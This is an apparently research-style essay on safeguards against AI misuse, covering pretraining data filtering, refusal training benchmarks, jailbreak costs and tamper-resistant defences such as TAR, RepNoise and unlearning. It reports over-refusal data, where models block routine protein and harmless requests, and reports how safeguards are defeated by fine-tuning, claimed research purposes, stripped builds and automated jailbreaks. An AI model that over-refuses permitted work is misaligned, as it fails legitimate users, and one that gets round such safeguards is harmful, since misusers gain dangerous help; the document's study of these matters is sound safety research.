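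In 2025 the team did not think this failure was very serious. They argued that the model adds little, because someone who can find the right paper through a search tool can read it without the model's help. This argument about uplift depends on how much more a model can do with a paper than the person who found it can.

### Filtering words instead of documents

A filter that keeps or removes whole documents will make some mistakes. An article about a hospital merger may include two sentences on how doctors treat sepsis. Keeping the article teaches the model about sepsis, while removing it also removes a page of harmless business news. Small fragments like these add up. GPT-2, an early language model from 2019, learned basic French from phrases that appeared now and then in its English training documents.

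Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried removing single tokens from the training data. In one version, the model still sees the unwanted tokens as context for the rest of the sentence, but the training algorithm makes no adjustment for them, so the model does not learn to produce them. The other version also replaces those tokens with a blank marker. Rathi works at Anthropic and Stanford, and Radford, who now works independently, led the work on GPT-2.

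The researchers' models were too small to show any dangerous ability, filtered or not, so they used medicine as a stand-in. They tried to remove medical knowledge and keep everything else, including neighbouring parts of biology. In a series of models with 521 million weights, they varied the filter's strictness to remove anywhere from 3% to 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering out individual tokens always preserved more of the model's knowledge of biology than filtering out whole documents.

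They also trained models of different sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, to see whether filtering works better or worse as models grow. They expressed the result as a slowdown, meaning how much less computing an unfiltered model would need to predict the words of medical articles as well as a filtered one. At the largest size, an unfiltered model would need about one seven-thousandth of the computing that the token-filtered model had used, and about one thirtieth of what the document-filtered model had used. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

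The factor of 7,000 is an extrapolation. The models in the study span only two or three orders of magnitude in computing, so a comparison across nearly four extends the trend below the smallest model that Rathi and Radford trained. The gap between 7,000 and 30 is more trustworthy than either figure alone. The slowdown also describes how little medicine a model learns from the text that the filter leaves behind, so it does not mean that someone with medical textbooks would need 7,000 times the computing to teach the model their contents.

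Other tests gave similar results. The filtered models with 1.8 billion weights scored at about chance on questions from American and Indian medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. On open-ended health questions, an AI judge rated the token-filtered models' answers ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's, while document filtering reduced correctness less. Token filtering was about ten times as robust to hostile fine-tuning as a leading method for erasing knowledge after training.

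Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models responded better to refusal training on medical questions than the unfiltered model did. Many researchers had worried that filtering would make refusal training harder, because a model that knows nothing about a subject might not recognise the questions it should decline. A developer who filters does not seem to have to give up refusals, at least when the subject removed is a body of knowledge.

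The approach still requires deciding, billions of times, which words count as medical. Rathi and Radford trained small classifiers to do this, which used only a fraction of the computing that pretraining took. A poor classifier could still work if they set it to remove too much and the model had enough pretraining to make up for the lost harmless text.

### What the companies have disclosed

Anthropic published its own filtering experiment, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, in August 2025. Chen, Tucker and colleagues used a classifier to find and remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then pretrained models from scratch on the rest. They report that filtering reduced accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% in relative terms and preserved the models' useful abilities.

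That 33% reduction corresponds to a drop of 2.9 percentage points in accuracy, from 33.7% to 30.8%, according to an unofficial summary of *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. The two figures are consistent if guessing scores 25%. The unfiltered model then scored 8.7 points above chance, and the filter removed a third of that lead, so most of the small amount the model knew survived. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* had a considerably larger effect, but the tests, the models and the removed subjects all differ, and nobody has established which of these explains the gap.

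Developers have published little about how they filter training data for the models people use. OpenAI said it filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biological knowledge, out of the pretraining data for the open-weight model it released in August 2025. Stella Biderman, who proposed the idea behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the large companies could easily do this but are "incredibly secretive". She attributed the secrecy to competition and worries about copyright. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed the developers' statements on filtering and found none that specified what the company had removed, how much, or how it had checked the result, so outsiders cannot estimate what the filters achieved.

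### A filtered model near the frontier

In October 2026, the Beijing developer Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model nearly as capable as the best closed models, and said it had deliberately weakened the model's hacking skills before publishing the weights. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the company removed cybersecurity data from the training material while preserving the model's general coding skills. The model scored 81.0% on an in-house test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained with the cybersecurity data.

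*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), a commentary on Moonshot's announcement, describes the test. It uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system, with the usual protections switched on. The model gets a short hint and three attempts to take control of the program. Maier welcomes the comparison as a rare one, but thinks the effect is more modest than Moonshot makes it seem.

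The results support his view. The filtered model fails twice as often as the unfiltered one, but it still solves nine tasks for every ten that the unfiltered one solves. The true difference could be smaller or larger. Both percentages are consistent with a test of only 21 tasks, of which the unfiltered model solved 19 and the filtered model solved 17. A larger test could give the same percentages, but if the test was that small, the whole difference is two tasks.

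There are at least two possible reasons why Moonshot's filter achieved so much less than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. One is that the filtering may have come too late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which came out earlier in the year. Maier reports that the company removed security material from mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and from reinforcement learning. Kimi K3 may already have learned plenty about hacking in pretraining, in which case the filter only kept the new model from learning more advanced material. The other is that breaking into software takes much the same skills as writing and repairing it, which Moonshot had good reason to keep.

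The company published the weights on schedule. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that anyone could download them from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. The full model has 2.8 trillion weights, so few people own equipment that can run it, but others can rent what they need.

In December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks for practicing attacks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that on three new ranges the model did about as well as a closed model that Anthropic had released in June, and that no open-weight model had reached this level before. Neither model completed the institute's hardest range.

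Moonshot had said that it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and the outside test is consistent with that, since closed models had already reached the same level. But for a criminal who wants a model that no company monitors, Kimi K3.1 Pro did add something to the open-weight models he could already download. Even after filtering, it beat Kimi K3 on Moonshot's own test. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that Kimi K3 had scored 32.2% in a British and American assessment, while leading American models averaged 76.2%.

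The institute estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, and it thinks this gap has roughly held. If Moonshot's filter caused any delay, it was too short to show up in that estimate. An unfiltered Kimi K3.1 Pro might have narrowed the gap, but only Moonshot has the version needed to test this.

### Facts, skills and tendencies

Filtering has also failed to make models reliably safer. In 2025 two other groups, Maini and colleagues and Li and colleagues, trained models on data from which they had removed toxic and other harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues report that both groups found that, after safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than the unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues ran further tests on the models from Maini's group. The filtered versions were not consistently harder to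 corrupt by fine-tuning, and a few bad examples in the prompt could make them misbehave.

Maini's and Li's groups both suggested that a model has to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. A model that has read a great deal of abuse has some internal representation of it, which safety training can teach the model to steer away from. The training is less effective if the model has read none. This explains the results on toxicity, but by the same reasoning filtering out dangerous biology should also backfire, and in *Deep Ignorance* it didn't.

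O'Brien and colleagues propose that the explanation holds for tendencies but not for knowledge. A tendency, such as being abusive or doing whatever a user asks, doesn't require exact information. A model can put together an insult from ordinary words and grammar, which it has learned from millions of harmless documents, so removing the abusive ones leaves the ability in place. But a fact about how a particular mutation changes a particular virus appears in only a small number of papers, and a model that has read none of them can't easily produce it from everything else it knows.

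They call this speculation, and no one has yet tested it properly. The studies it is meant to reconcile used different models, filters and attacks. Rathi and Radford found that their models could learn to decline medical questions without knowing any medicine, which fits the speculation, but they did not try the same with toxicity. A fairer test would remove each kind of text separately from the same collection, train a model on what remains each time, and attack all the models in the same way.

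Much real misuse also falls between the two categories. Breaking into software, for example, is a skill that a model builds from many others, most of them useful, rather than a list of facts or a habit of behaviour. The small effect at Moonshot is about what one would expect if filtering works less well on such skills. If the proposal is right, filtering suits a fairly narrow class of misuse, with biological weapons as the clearest example. These weapons are also among the gravest dangers that writers on misuse discuss, so filtering could still be very valuable even if it worked only on them.

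### Whether filtering is enough

By autumn 2026 O'Brien himself had become more sceptical about filtering as a safeguard for open-weight models. He stood by the experiments but thought he had presented them too favourably. He thought the paper should have put more stress on an attacker's ability to fine-tune a filtered model on the missing material or supply it in the prompt. He also withdrew the argument that giving a model a document adds little because the misuser could read it himself. That had seemed reasonable when models were mostly chatbots. A year later, although O'Brien could program well, he was getting enormous help from AI agents that ran his experiments around the clock, and he saw no reason why a misuser with the right documents would not benefit similarly.

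O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models become more capable. This is compatible with Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering becomes more effective in larger models, because they measured how much a model learns from the material that a filter misses. O'Brien is concerned with what a capable model can do if somebody gives it the missing text, or if it works out the missing step from the general science it was allowed to learn. A larger model could know less virology than a small one and still learn it far faster from a single paper.

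O'Brien would like open-weight developers to invest in methods that stop a model from learning a dangerous subject later, or from reasoning about it when given the information. In *Deep Ignorance*, circuit breaking prevented such reasoning until the model was fine-tuned, and researchers are working on other tamper-resistant methods. O'Brien thinks the necessary science does not exist yet, so developers cannot solve the problem by doing more of what they already do.

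The case for filtering is that it costs little and changes who can misuse a model. Someone who has fine-tuned away the refusals of a filtered model still needs the missing documents and has to know enough to choose the right ones. Many people with bad intentions but no scientific training would fail at that. A trained virologist would probably succeed, but also has less need of the model. The filter matters most for people in between, who know enough to find the papers but not enough to use them without help. O'Brien's worry about AI agents is also most serious for this group, and no study has yet tested how they would do with a filtered model.

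The objections are weaker for closed models, because users do not have the weights and the company can monitor what they paste into the prompt. If a user occasionally gets past every other check, filtering offers protection because the model lacks the information they want. A filtered model can still use sensitive information in documents it is given, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest taking advantage of this. A company could keep the sensitive papers in a separate database and connect the model to it only for users it trusts. A vaccine researcher with a verified account could then use the model to look up what they need, while an anonymous user would get the same model without access to the database.

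## Training models to refuse harmful requests

A model that learns chemistry from unfiltered text also learns something about explosives. Refusal training makes the model less likely to share that knowledge without removing it. This training needs far less data than pretraining, and most people who use chatbots have had a request refused because of it.

### How a model learns to decline

The simplest method is to train on examples. The developer collects harmful requests, pairs each with a refusal, and fine-tunes the model on these pairs together with ordinary questions and good answers. This makes the model more likely to refuse requests that resemble the harmful ones. The model has to generalise from the examples because it has no list of forbidden subjects, and it can generalise wrongly.

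In preference training, the model writes two answers to the same request and a person picks the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r*, such that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)). If A scores two points higher than B, raters should prefer A about 88% of the time. The developer then trains the original model to write answers that score highly. If raters prefer a polite refusal to a working recipe for a bomb, refusals of that kind become more likely. The same raters also favor helpful answers, so the model's behavior depends a lot on how the developer tells them to weigh helpfulness against avoiding harm.

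A third method starts from written principles. Anthropic's version, Constitutional AI, has the model criticise and rewrite its own answers using a list of principles, and an AI system makes many of the comparisons that human raters would otherwise make. If the company publishes the principles, outsiders can read them and see what it was aiming for. The principles affect the model only through the examples and scores produced with them, so the model may not always follow them.

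### Changing the refusals and nothing else

Most comparisons of refusal involve models that differ in many other ways. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) changed only the example refusals used to train each base model. They fine-tuned four base models with 7 to 9 billion weights, each on 1,024 ordinary questions with answers and 256 harmful requests with refusals. In the standard version, each refusal was a stock apology followed by a reason. Other versions had only the apology, only the reason, or a reason that named the particular danger in the request.

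Every version refused nearly all openly harmful requests. For the two models that Kim and Kim report on most fully, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, no version complied with more than 8% of them. The versions differed much more on harmless questions that contain alarming words. After the standard training, the Llama model answered only 40% of these questions, and declined, for example, to explain how to blow up a balloon. The version trained on specific reasons answered 75%. For Mistral, the figures were 52% and 84%.

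Kim and Kim explain this by distinguishing a request's meaning from its surface wording. The same apology follows every harmful example in the training data, so the model can learn to produce it whenever a request contains words like "blow up". If each refusal instead gives a reason specific to the request, the reply depends more on the request's meaning.

Dropping the apology also raised Mistral's compliance with harmful requests from 1% or less to between 4% and 6%, depending on the test. Kim and Kim regard safety as comparable, but the difference could matter if a misuser sends many requests. On harder tests, with requests designed to get past refusals, the models trained on apologies alone did worst, complying about a quarter of the time. The versions with reasons complied 15% to 21% of the time.

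The phrasing of 256 examples can determine whether a model refuses a quarter or more than half of the honest people who ask an alarming-sounding question. But every version in the experiment included refusal examples, so it does not measure the overall effect of refusal training.

### A test of help for terrorists

A benchmark published in July 2026 comes closer to that, because it included two models with their refusals removed. Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works against terrorist use of the internet, put almost 2,500 prompts to 27 models and announced the results in *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026). The prompts came from real terrorist uses of technology, and each was a single question with no follow-up.

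The models refused outright in 57% of responses. In another 15%, they opened with a refusal or a warning but still supplied the content, which Tech Against Terrorism calls hedged compliance. A program that checks only the first line for an apology would count these as refusals. Around a third of all responses gave usable help beyond what a web search easily finds, so some of the answers that weren't outright refusals were of little use.

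The researchers also varied the stated purpose of a request but kept its technical content the same. The models complied 17% of the time when the user said they wanted to cause harm and 42% of the time when the user claimed to be doing research.

Refusals also depended heavily on the subject. The models refused roughly 80% of requests about explosives, but only around a third of those involving edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or getting hold of firearms. One would expect this pattern if the training examples had concentrated on bombs. Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to extend refusal training beyond the most recognisable threats.

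Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with MiniMax from China close behind. Two models from the French company Mistral ranked lowest apart from the two stripped builds, which outsiders made by altering open-weight models. Those builds complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

### The developer's training and the user's wording

When the user admits to a harmful purpose, the average model complies 17% of the time and the stripped builds about 95%, a gap of 78 percentage points. When the user claims to be doing research, the average model's compliance rises by 25 points. By this rough comparison, training affects compliance considerably more than wording does, but changing the stated purpose undoes about a third of the training's effect.

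The calculation assumes that the other models, without refusal training, would behave like the two models that had it removed. Two altered models are weak evidence for that. Each of the two should be compared with its own original version, and a model that never had refusal training might behave differently from one that had it removed.

The effect of wording also depends on the developer. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same biology questions under four sets of background instructions, of the kind a deployer writes. Refusal rates varied by less than 7 percentage points for two Claude models, and by 27 to 87 points for the other three, from Mistral, DeepSeek and Amazon. Every model received the same instructions, so the difference in their effect came from how each company built its model or service.

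A model that ignored stated purposes altogether would not obviously be better, since some people who say they are researchers are telling the truth, though the model cannot check. A stated purpose could reasonably affect how the model responds to a request for an account of how extremist groups recruit, but perhaps it should make no difference when someone asks for a working bomb recipe, because a mistake would do so much harm.

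Tech Against Terrorism describes its results as a deliberately conservative floor, because its prompts were single questions, only in English, and covered 26 of its 151 kinds of misuse. A misuser who is refused can ask again or try another model, which affects total misuse in the ways described earlier. But a longer conversation can also make a model more likely to refuse. Gizmodo quotes a chatbot that declined to say where to buy knives because the same user had already asked about revenge on bullies, school stabbings and the map of a particular school. A model can't detect such a pattern in a test that sends each question alone.

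A model that refuses a prompt once may answer it when asked again. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, took harmless prompts that six commercial models had refused once and sent each prompt four more times. Depending on the model, 2% to 15% of the prompts then got a mixture of refusals and answers, or 22% to 34% by a looser count. Most refusals of harmless prompts are therefore stable.

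The partial sample also makes the ranking of models less reliable. The 27 models gave 2,500 responses, or about 90 each, so a difference of ten percentage points between two models could easily be due to chance. The effect of the stated purpose is much more reliable because it is based on many hundreds of responses in each group. Including the 125 omitted kinds of misuse could still raise or lower the overall figures, possibly by a lot, given how much the results for explosives and knives differed.

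### How far current models differ

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports that a range of models complied with 21% of harmful requests overall, from 8% for Llama-3.1-8B to 38% for the reasoning version of Qwen3-32B. Compliance also varied by subject, from 5% of requests about violent crime to 53% of those for specialised advice.

Weidener and colleagues at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence found a much wider spread in biology. In May 2026, they tested 19 models on 141 requests about designing proteins. The requests came in sets of three with the same task, such as designing a molecule that binds tightly to a target. The first request in each set targeted an ordinary human protein, the second a protein from a dangerous germ, and the third a protein from a tightly controlled germ or toxin. A separate set of 15 requests asked openly for something harmful. The table shows how often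 some of the models refused.

| Model | Human proteins | Controlled germs and toxins | Openly harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% |

In a study by Weidener and colleagues, refusal rates across the 141 main requests ranged from 0.1% for Llama to 94.6% for Kimi. In one of their statistical models, differences between AI models accounted for about three times as much of the variation in refusals as differences between requests. This fits the view that the developer's choices matter most, but the requests were deliberately worded alike, which limited how much the user's phrasing could affect the results.

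A model's refusal rate on one subject does not reliably predict its behaviour on another. Llama is the strictest model in one study and the most permissive in the other. The two versions differ in size and date, which makes the comparison imperfect, but the most likely explanation is that Meta trained its models to decline requests about violent crime and focused less on technical biology.

Newer models do not consistently refuse more or less often than older ones either. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models refused by default substantially less often than their predecessors. In biology, Weidener and colleagues found that Claude Opus came to refuse more often. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically, but version 4.7 refused 23 more of the 141 requests and accepted none that its predecessors had refused. Of the 23 additional refusals, 21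 concerned ordinary human proteins.

### The model and the filters around it

Tests of a hosted chatbot measure the trained model and the filters around it together. Jordan separated the two using the technical codes returned with each reply. Of 7,664 test prompts sent to Claude Opus 5 in August 2026, a classifier outside the model stopped 794 before the model had finished replying, and the model itself wrote 790 refusals. About half of what a user would experience as refusals therefore came from the classifier.

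The share of requests that a classifier blocks varies widely between services, which can distort comparisons of how often models refuse. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, Opus 5 wrote refusals to 60% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 to 98%. Blocking makes Opus 5 look more lax in this comparison, because the classifier had stopped another 35% of its requests and none of Haiku's. Nobody knows how Opus 5 would have replied to those requests.

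The same problem affects the most striking figures in *RefusalBench*. Of the 2,223 refusals from Anthropic's models, 2,218 gave the same kind of reason, which suggested to Weidener and colleagues that a filter was producing standard replies. They therefore read the result as a measure of Anthropic's whole service. The jump between Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could come from changes in training, the filter, or both.

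Companies that deploy a model can add safeguards to those from training. In late 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN tested ten chatbots by posing as people planning school shootings, assassinations and bombings. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the chatbots gave usable help about 75% of the time, and Perplexity did so every time. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half of the requests. Gizmodo, which had doubts about the test's rigour, describes My AI as a wrapper around ChatGPT, and ChatGPT was among the eight that mostly helped. If that description is right, Snapchat made OpenAI's model refuse more often, presumably through its own instructions and filters.

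Researchers can avoid the problem by running open-weight models on their own machines. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) ran 21 models this way, collected more than 7 million responses, and counted how often the models refused harmless requests and how often they gave unsafe answers to harmful ones. The table gives some of their results on one benchmark.

| Model | Refuses harmless requests | Answers harmful requests unsafely |
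|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Across all 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless requests was almost uncorrelated with the rate of answering harmful ones (*r* = −0.03). Airavata, an Indian model, refused two in five harmless requests and still answered more than one in ten harmful ones. Qwen rarely made either error, so a developer can make a model refuse harmful requests without making it refuse many harmless ones, at least on requests like those tested. Much of the content of the four benchmarks concerned offensive statements about social groups, where harmful requests are easier to identify than in protein design.

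Al Hasan and Biswas also found that models from the same family behaved alike across sizes and generations, which they attribute to post-training. This is a reasonable guess, but the evidence for it is weak because successive models from one company usually share pretraining data as well as safety training, and the difference between families was not statistically significant. Their two AI judges agreed well about which harmless requests a model had refused but much less well about which answers were harmful, so small differences in harmful compliance between studies may come from the choice of judge.

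### Models that act

People increasingly use models as agents, which carry out tasks with software instead of only answering. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text, with and without access to tools. On every test, every model failed to refuse harmful requests more often with tools than without. The average failure rate rose from 40.7% to 47.7% for open-weight models and from 22.1% to 26.3% for closed ones. The rate for Claude Opus 4.6, which was the lowest without tools, rose from 13.6% to 18.1%.

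*It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) gave misuse tasks to agents that operate a phone. The open-weight agents almost never refused. Qwen3.5-Plus, a large one, refused 2.2% of tasks at the first step. The commercial agents refused most openly malicious tasks, such as sending threats, but all but one rarely refused tasks in which each action looked ordinary. Some agents agreed at the first step and refused partway through, so a test that stops after the first reply underestimates how often they refuse.

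Refusals are also harder to identify in agents, which may leave a task unfinished because they lack the skill or the right tool. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore counts only explicit refusals on grounds of harm and reports failures of ability separately. It warns that models that do not explicitly refuse would not necessarily comply.

### Honest people who get refused

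The biology results show most clearly how refusals can hinder legitimate work. Kimi K2.6 refused more than nine in ten requests about ordinary human proteins, which are routine targets in drug research. When a model runs one step in a chain of automated laboratory software, a refusal stops the whole chain.

Weidener and colleagues score each model by subtracting its refusal rate on human proteins from its refusal rate on controlled germs and toxins. Grok 4.20 scores highest, at 0.79, although it ranks only seventh by how often it refuses. Claude Opus 4.7 scores 0.23 and Kimi K2.6 scores 0.04. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.67 and already refused every request about controlled germs and toxins, so the greater strictness of Opus 4.7 did not improve the score.

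The score is based on the assumption that a model should refuse the requests about controlled germs and toxins. This is debatable because those requests kept a legitimate research setting. One asked for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin, which could be a first step towards an antidote. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rises from 0.13 to 0.92 if the openly harmful requests are used as the standard instead. The model refused few of the requests about controlled germs and toxins, and gave partial help with caveats in 64% of its responses to them. Whether this was good judgement or compliance with caveats depends on who was asking, which no benchmark can determine.

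People who defend against a threat often need to ask the same questions as an attacker. An analyst who studies bomb-making manuals to get them taken down, for example, needs to know the same things as someone who wants to follow them. The models that answered 42% of "research" requests were giving terrorists the help that this analyst would want, so training a model to distrust stated purposes would hurt her first.

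Refusals can also shut out ordinary users, including members of the groups they are meant to protect. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, and that Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish.

When one model refuses a request, the user can turn to another. This reduces some of the harm that refusals do to legitimate users, but it also reduces the amount of misuse they prevent. A biologist whom Claude refuses can try Grok or an open-weight model, and will often get an answer. The harm is greatest where an employer allows only one service, or where the permissive models are not good enough for the work.

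### Casual and determined misusers

Researchers disagree about which users refusals stop. *RefusalBench* argues that a model that refuses more harmless requests is not necessarily better at resisting a motivated attacker. It cites earlier tests in which no model withstood every method of attack. On this view, extra strictness mainly inconveniences honest users and half-hearted attackers.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, gives some reason to think that strong safeguards also slow down determined people. FAR.AI estimated what an attacker using the team's automated tools would have to spend to find a reliable way past the safeguards of four leading models. The estimate was below $300 for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the team found no reliable way past the safeguards and put the cost above $14,000. These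 figures cover refusal training, filters and monitoring together, so they do not show how much the training contributed. The team also held back some attacks and expects a skilled attacker to do better than its tools did.

FAR.AI doubts that it is enough for one company to make its models expensive to jailbreak. It expects an attacker who is refused to try several models until he gives up, attracts attention or finds one with weak safeguards. His cost is then the price of jailbreaking the least protected model that can do what he wants, which was very low in July 2026.

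Both positions can be right about different people. Someone who types a question in anger and gets a refusal may never ask again. In the chatbot test, Claude actively discouraged violence in 76% of its responses to researchers posing as would-be attackers, compared with an average of 12% for all ten chatbots. Such a reply might change a person's intentions as well as deny them information, but nobody has followed real users after a refusal to see what they did next.

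Refusals deter an organised group less, because it can download an open-weight model that has been altered to comply with nearly everything. They still constrain the group when the best closed models can do something that no altered model can. In hacking, for example, open-weight models have lagged behind the best closed models by some months.

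## Safeguards meant to survive changes to the weights

An open-weight model that refuses harmful requests at release may later stop refusing them, because refusals are among the first behaviors that further training disrupts.

### Why refusals wear off

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to lower a number called the loss, which measures how far the model's answers are from those in the new dataset. If a shop fine-tunes a model on its customer-service records, the loss falls as the replies come to resemble the records. The loss does not measure whether the model still refuses to explain how to make a bomb. The same weights also affect many behaviours, so changing them for one task can disrupt others. Training on records in which an assistant does whatever each customer asks may well make the model more likely to do what anybody asks.

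*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets weakens safety training, though less than fine-tuning on harmful ones. A shop that fine-tunes a model for its chatbot may therefore weaken the safeguards unintentionally, and a fraudster may then be able to misuse the chatbot without tampering with the model.

A tamper-resistant safeguard is meant to survive changes to the weights, whether a careless business or a deliberate attacker makes them. The developer can only work on the safeguard before release, and an attacker can then study the released model for as long as he likes. The model also has to stay useful. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that a developer could get strong resistance by overwriting the weights with random noise, but nobody would want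 the model.

### Practising against a simulated attacker

The method that Tamirisa and colleagues proposed, called TAR, rehearses the attack during training. The developer first gives the model an ordinary safeguard, then repeatedly fine-tunes a copy as an attacker would, checks how well the safeguard survived, and adjusts the original weights so that it would have survived better. In simplified form, training looks for the weights θ that minimise

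λ₁ × average of L_safety(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

attack(θ) is the model's weights after a simulated attack, and the average is over many such attacks. L_safety is high if the attack worked. L_retain is high if the model has got worse at ordinary text or its internal activity has drifted from its original state. The developer uses the two λs to set how much each loss counts.

The choice of L_safety matters a lot. When the team tried to make the attacker's loss as large as possible, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of the attacker's training, and the attacker quickly recovered. They did better by training the model so that, after the attack, it spread its predictions for dangerous text as evenly as possible over many possible next words. This eventually hindered the simulated attacker throughout the training run.

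TAR's developers designed it mainly to restrict knowledge useful for weapons. In their own tests, which used up to 26 attacks, it resisted hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. They also built a version to protect refusals, but reported only a marginal benefit.

### Scrambling and unlearning

Other methods change how the model processes harmful material. One is circuit breaking, the comparison method in *Deep Ignorance*. Another is RepNoise, which trains the model so that harmful questions and answers produce activity close to random noise in its internal layers. In theory, this leaves an attacker no orderly activity to build on. RepNoise's developers reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

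Unlearning is a broader name for attempts to take a body of knowledge out of a finished model. Most unlearning methods minimise a sum of the form

L_suppress(forget set) + λ × L_retain(retain set)

The forget set contains the unwanted material, and the retain set contains things the model should still know. The simplest version of L_suppress rewards the model for assigning low probability to the answers in the forget set. A method called RMU instead scrambles the model's internal activity, much as RepNoise does.

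Both terms describe the model as it is at release, while an attacker cares about how fast it can change. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, make this precise. In one small training step of size η, they show, the model's forbidden ability can rise by at most about

η × C × ‖g‖

where C is a constant and g is the part of the attacker's update that points in directions affecting that ability. The present level of the ability appears nowhere in the bound. Two models can give identical answers today and differ a great deal in how quickly the same lesson would take hold.

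They tested this with facts about invented authors, which the model had never seen. RMU, an unlearning method, lowered the model's score for reproducing those facts to 0.032, but fine-tuning on other facts about the same authors raised it to 0.257. With a second unlearning method, fine-tuning raised the score from 0.112 to 0.326.

### Blocking what a model could learn later

Li and colleagues therefore try to make g small. Each layer of a modern language model contains units called gates, which let a signal through or hold it back. If the input to a gate is strongly negative, the gate is nearly shut, and a small change to its input makes almost no difference to its output. Fine-tuning uses such differences to work out how to adjust the weights, so a nearly shut gate limits how much the model can learn through it.

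The developer first trains a throwaway copy of the model on a sample of the forbidden subject and records which gates open wider. He then discards the copy, goes back to the original, and trains it on three terms:

L_suppress + λ₁ × L_seal + λ₂ × L_retain

L_seal is the average, over the chosen gates, of max(0, u − τ)², where u is the gate's input and τ is a negative threshold. A gate adds nothing to L_seal if its input is below the threshold, and adds more the further its input is above it. Using L_seal takes much less computation than penalising the attacker's update directly.

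"Sealing" is a strong word for a treatment that reduced the average sensitivity of the chosen gates by about a quarter. The smallest of the six models scored 12.4 on the invented authors after five rounds of fine-tuning, compared with 16.3 with no defence and 12.9 with the best rival method. The largest, with 9 billion weights, scored 92.9, slightly worse than the 90.9 it scored with no defence. It did much better, at 45.1, when the developer had trained against the same facts the attacker would use, which a real developer could seldom count on.

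The method looks better on dangerous biology. After 125 updates of hostile training, an undefended model answered 65.4% of the questions correctly and the sealed model 34.1%, while guessing would score 25%. But a model treated with RMU, an older and simpler method, scored 34.8%, and no attack in this part of the study ran longer than 150 updates. So far the paper's account of what is wrong with unlearning is more convincing than its solution. Encouragingly, the sealed models could still learn harmless subjects about as well as the others.

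### What outside testers found

Most claims that a safeguard is durable come from the people who invented it. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-tested TAR and RepNoise within the limits the inventors had set and found that small changes in how the tests were run could make either defence fail. The current version of the TAR paper claims resistance to hundreds of fine-tuning steps, whereas Qi, Wei and colleagues record an earlier claim of up to 5,000.

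Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, tested ten earlier defences, including RepNoise, which Rosati helped to invent. They counted the steps each model took to score 60% on the dangerous-biology questions, and repeated the count under five ordinary training settings. The table gives the slowest and fastest results for four of the models.

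| Model | Steps under the slowest setting | Steps under the fastest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no defence | 93 | 10 |
| Llama with RepNoise | Not reached in 510 | 30 |
| Llama with TAR | Not reached in 510 | 66 |
| *Deep Ignorance* model, strong filter | Not reached in 510 | 126 |

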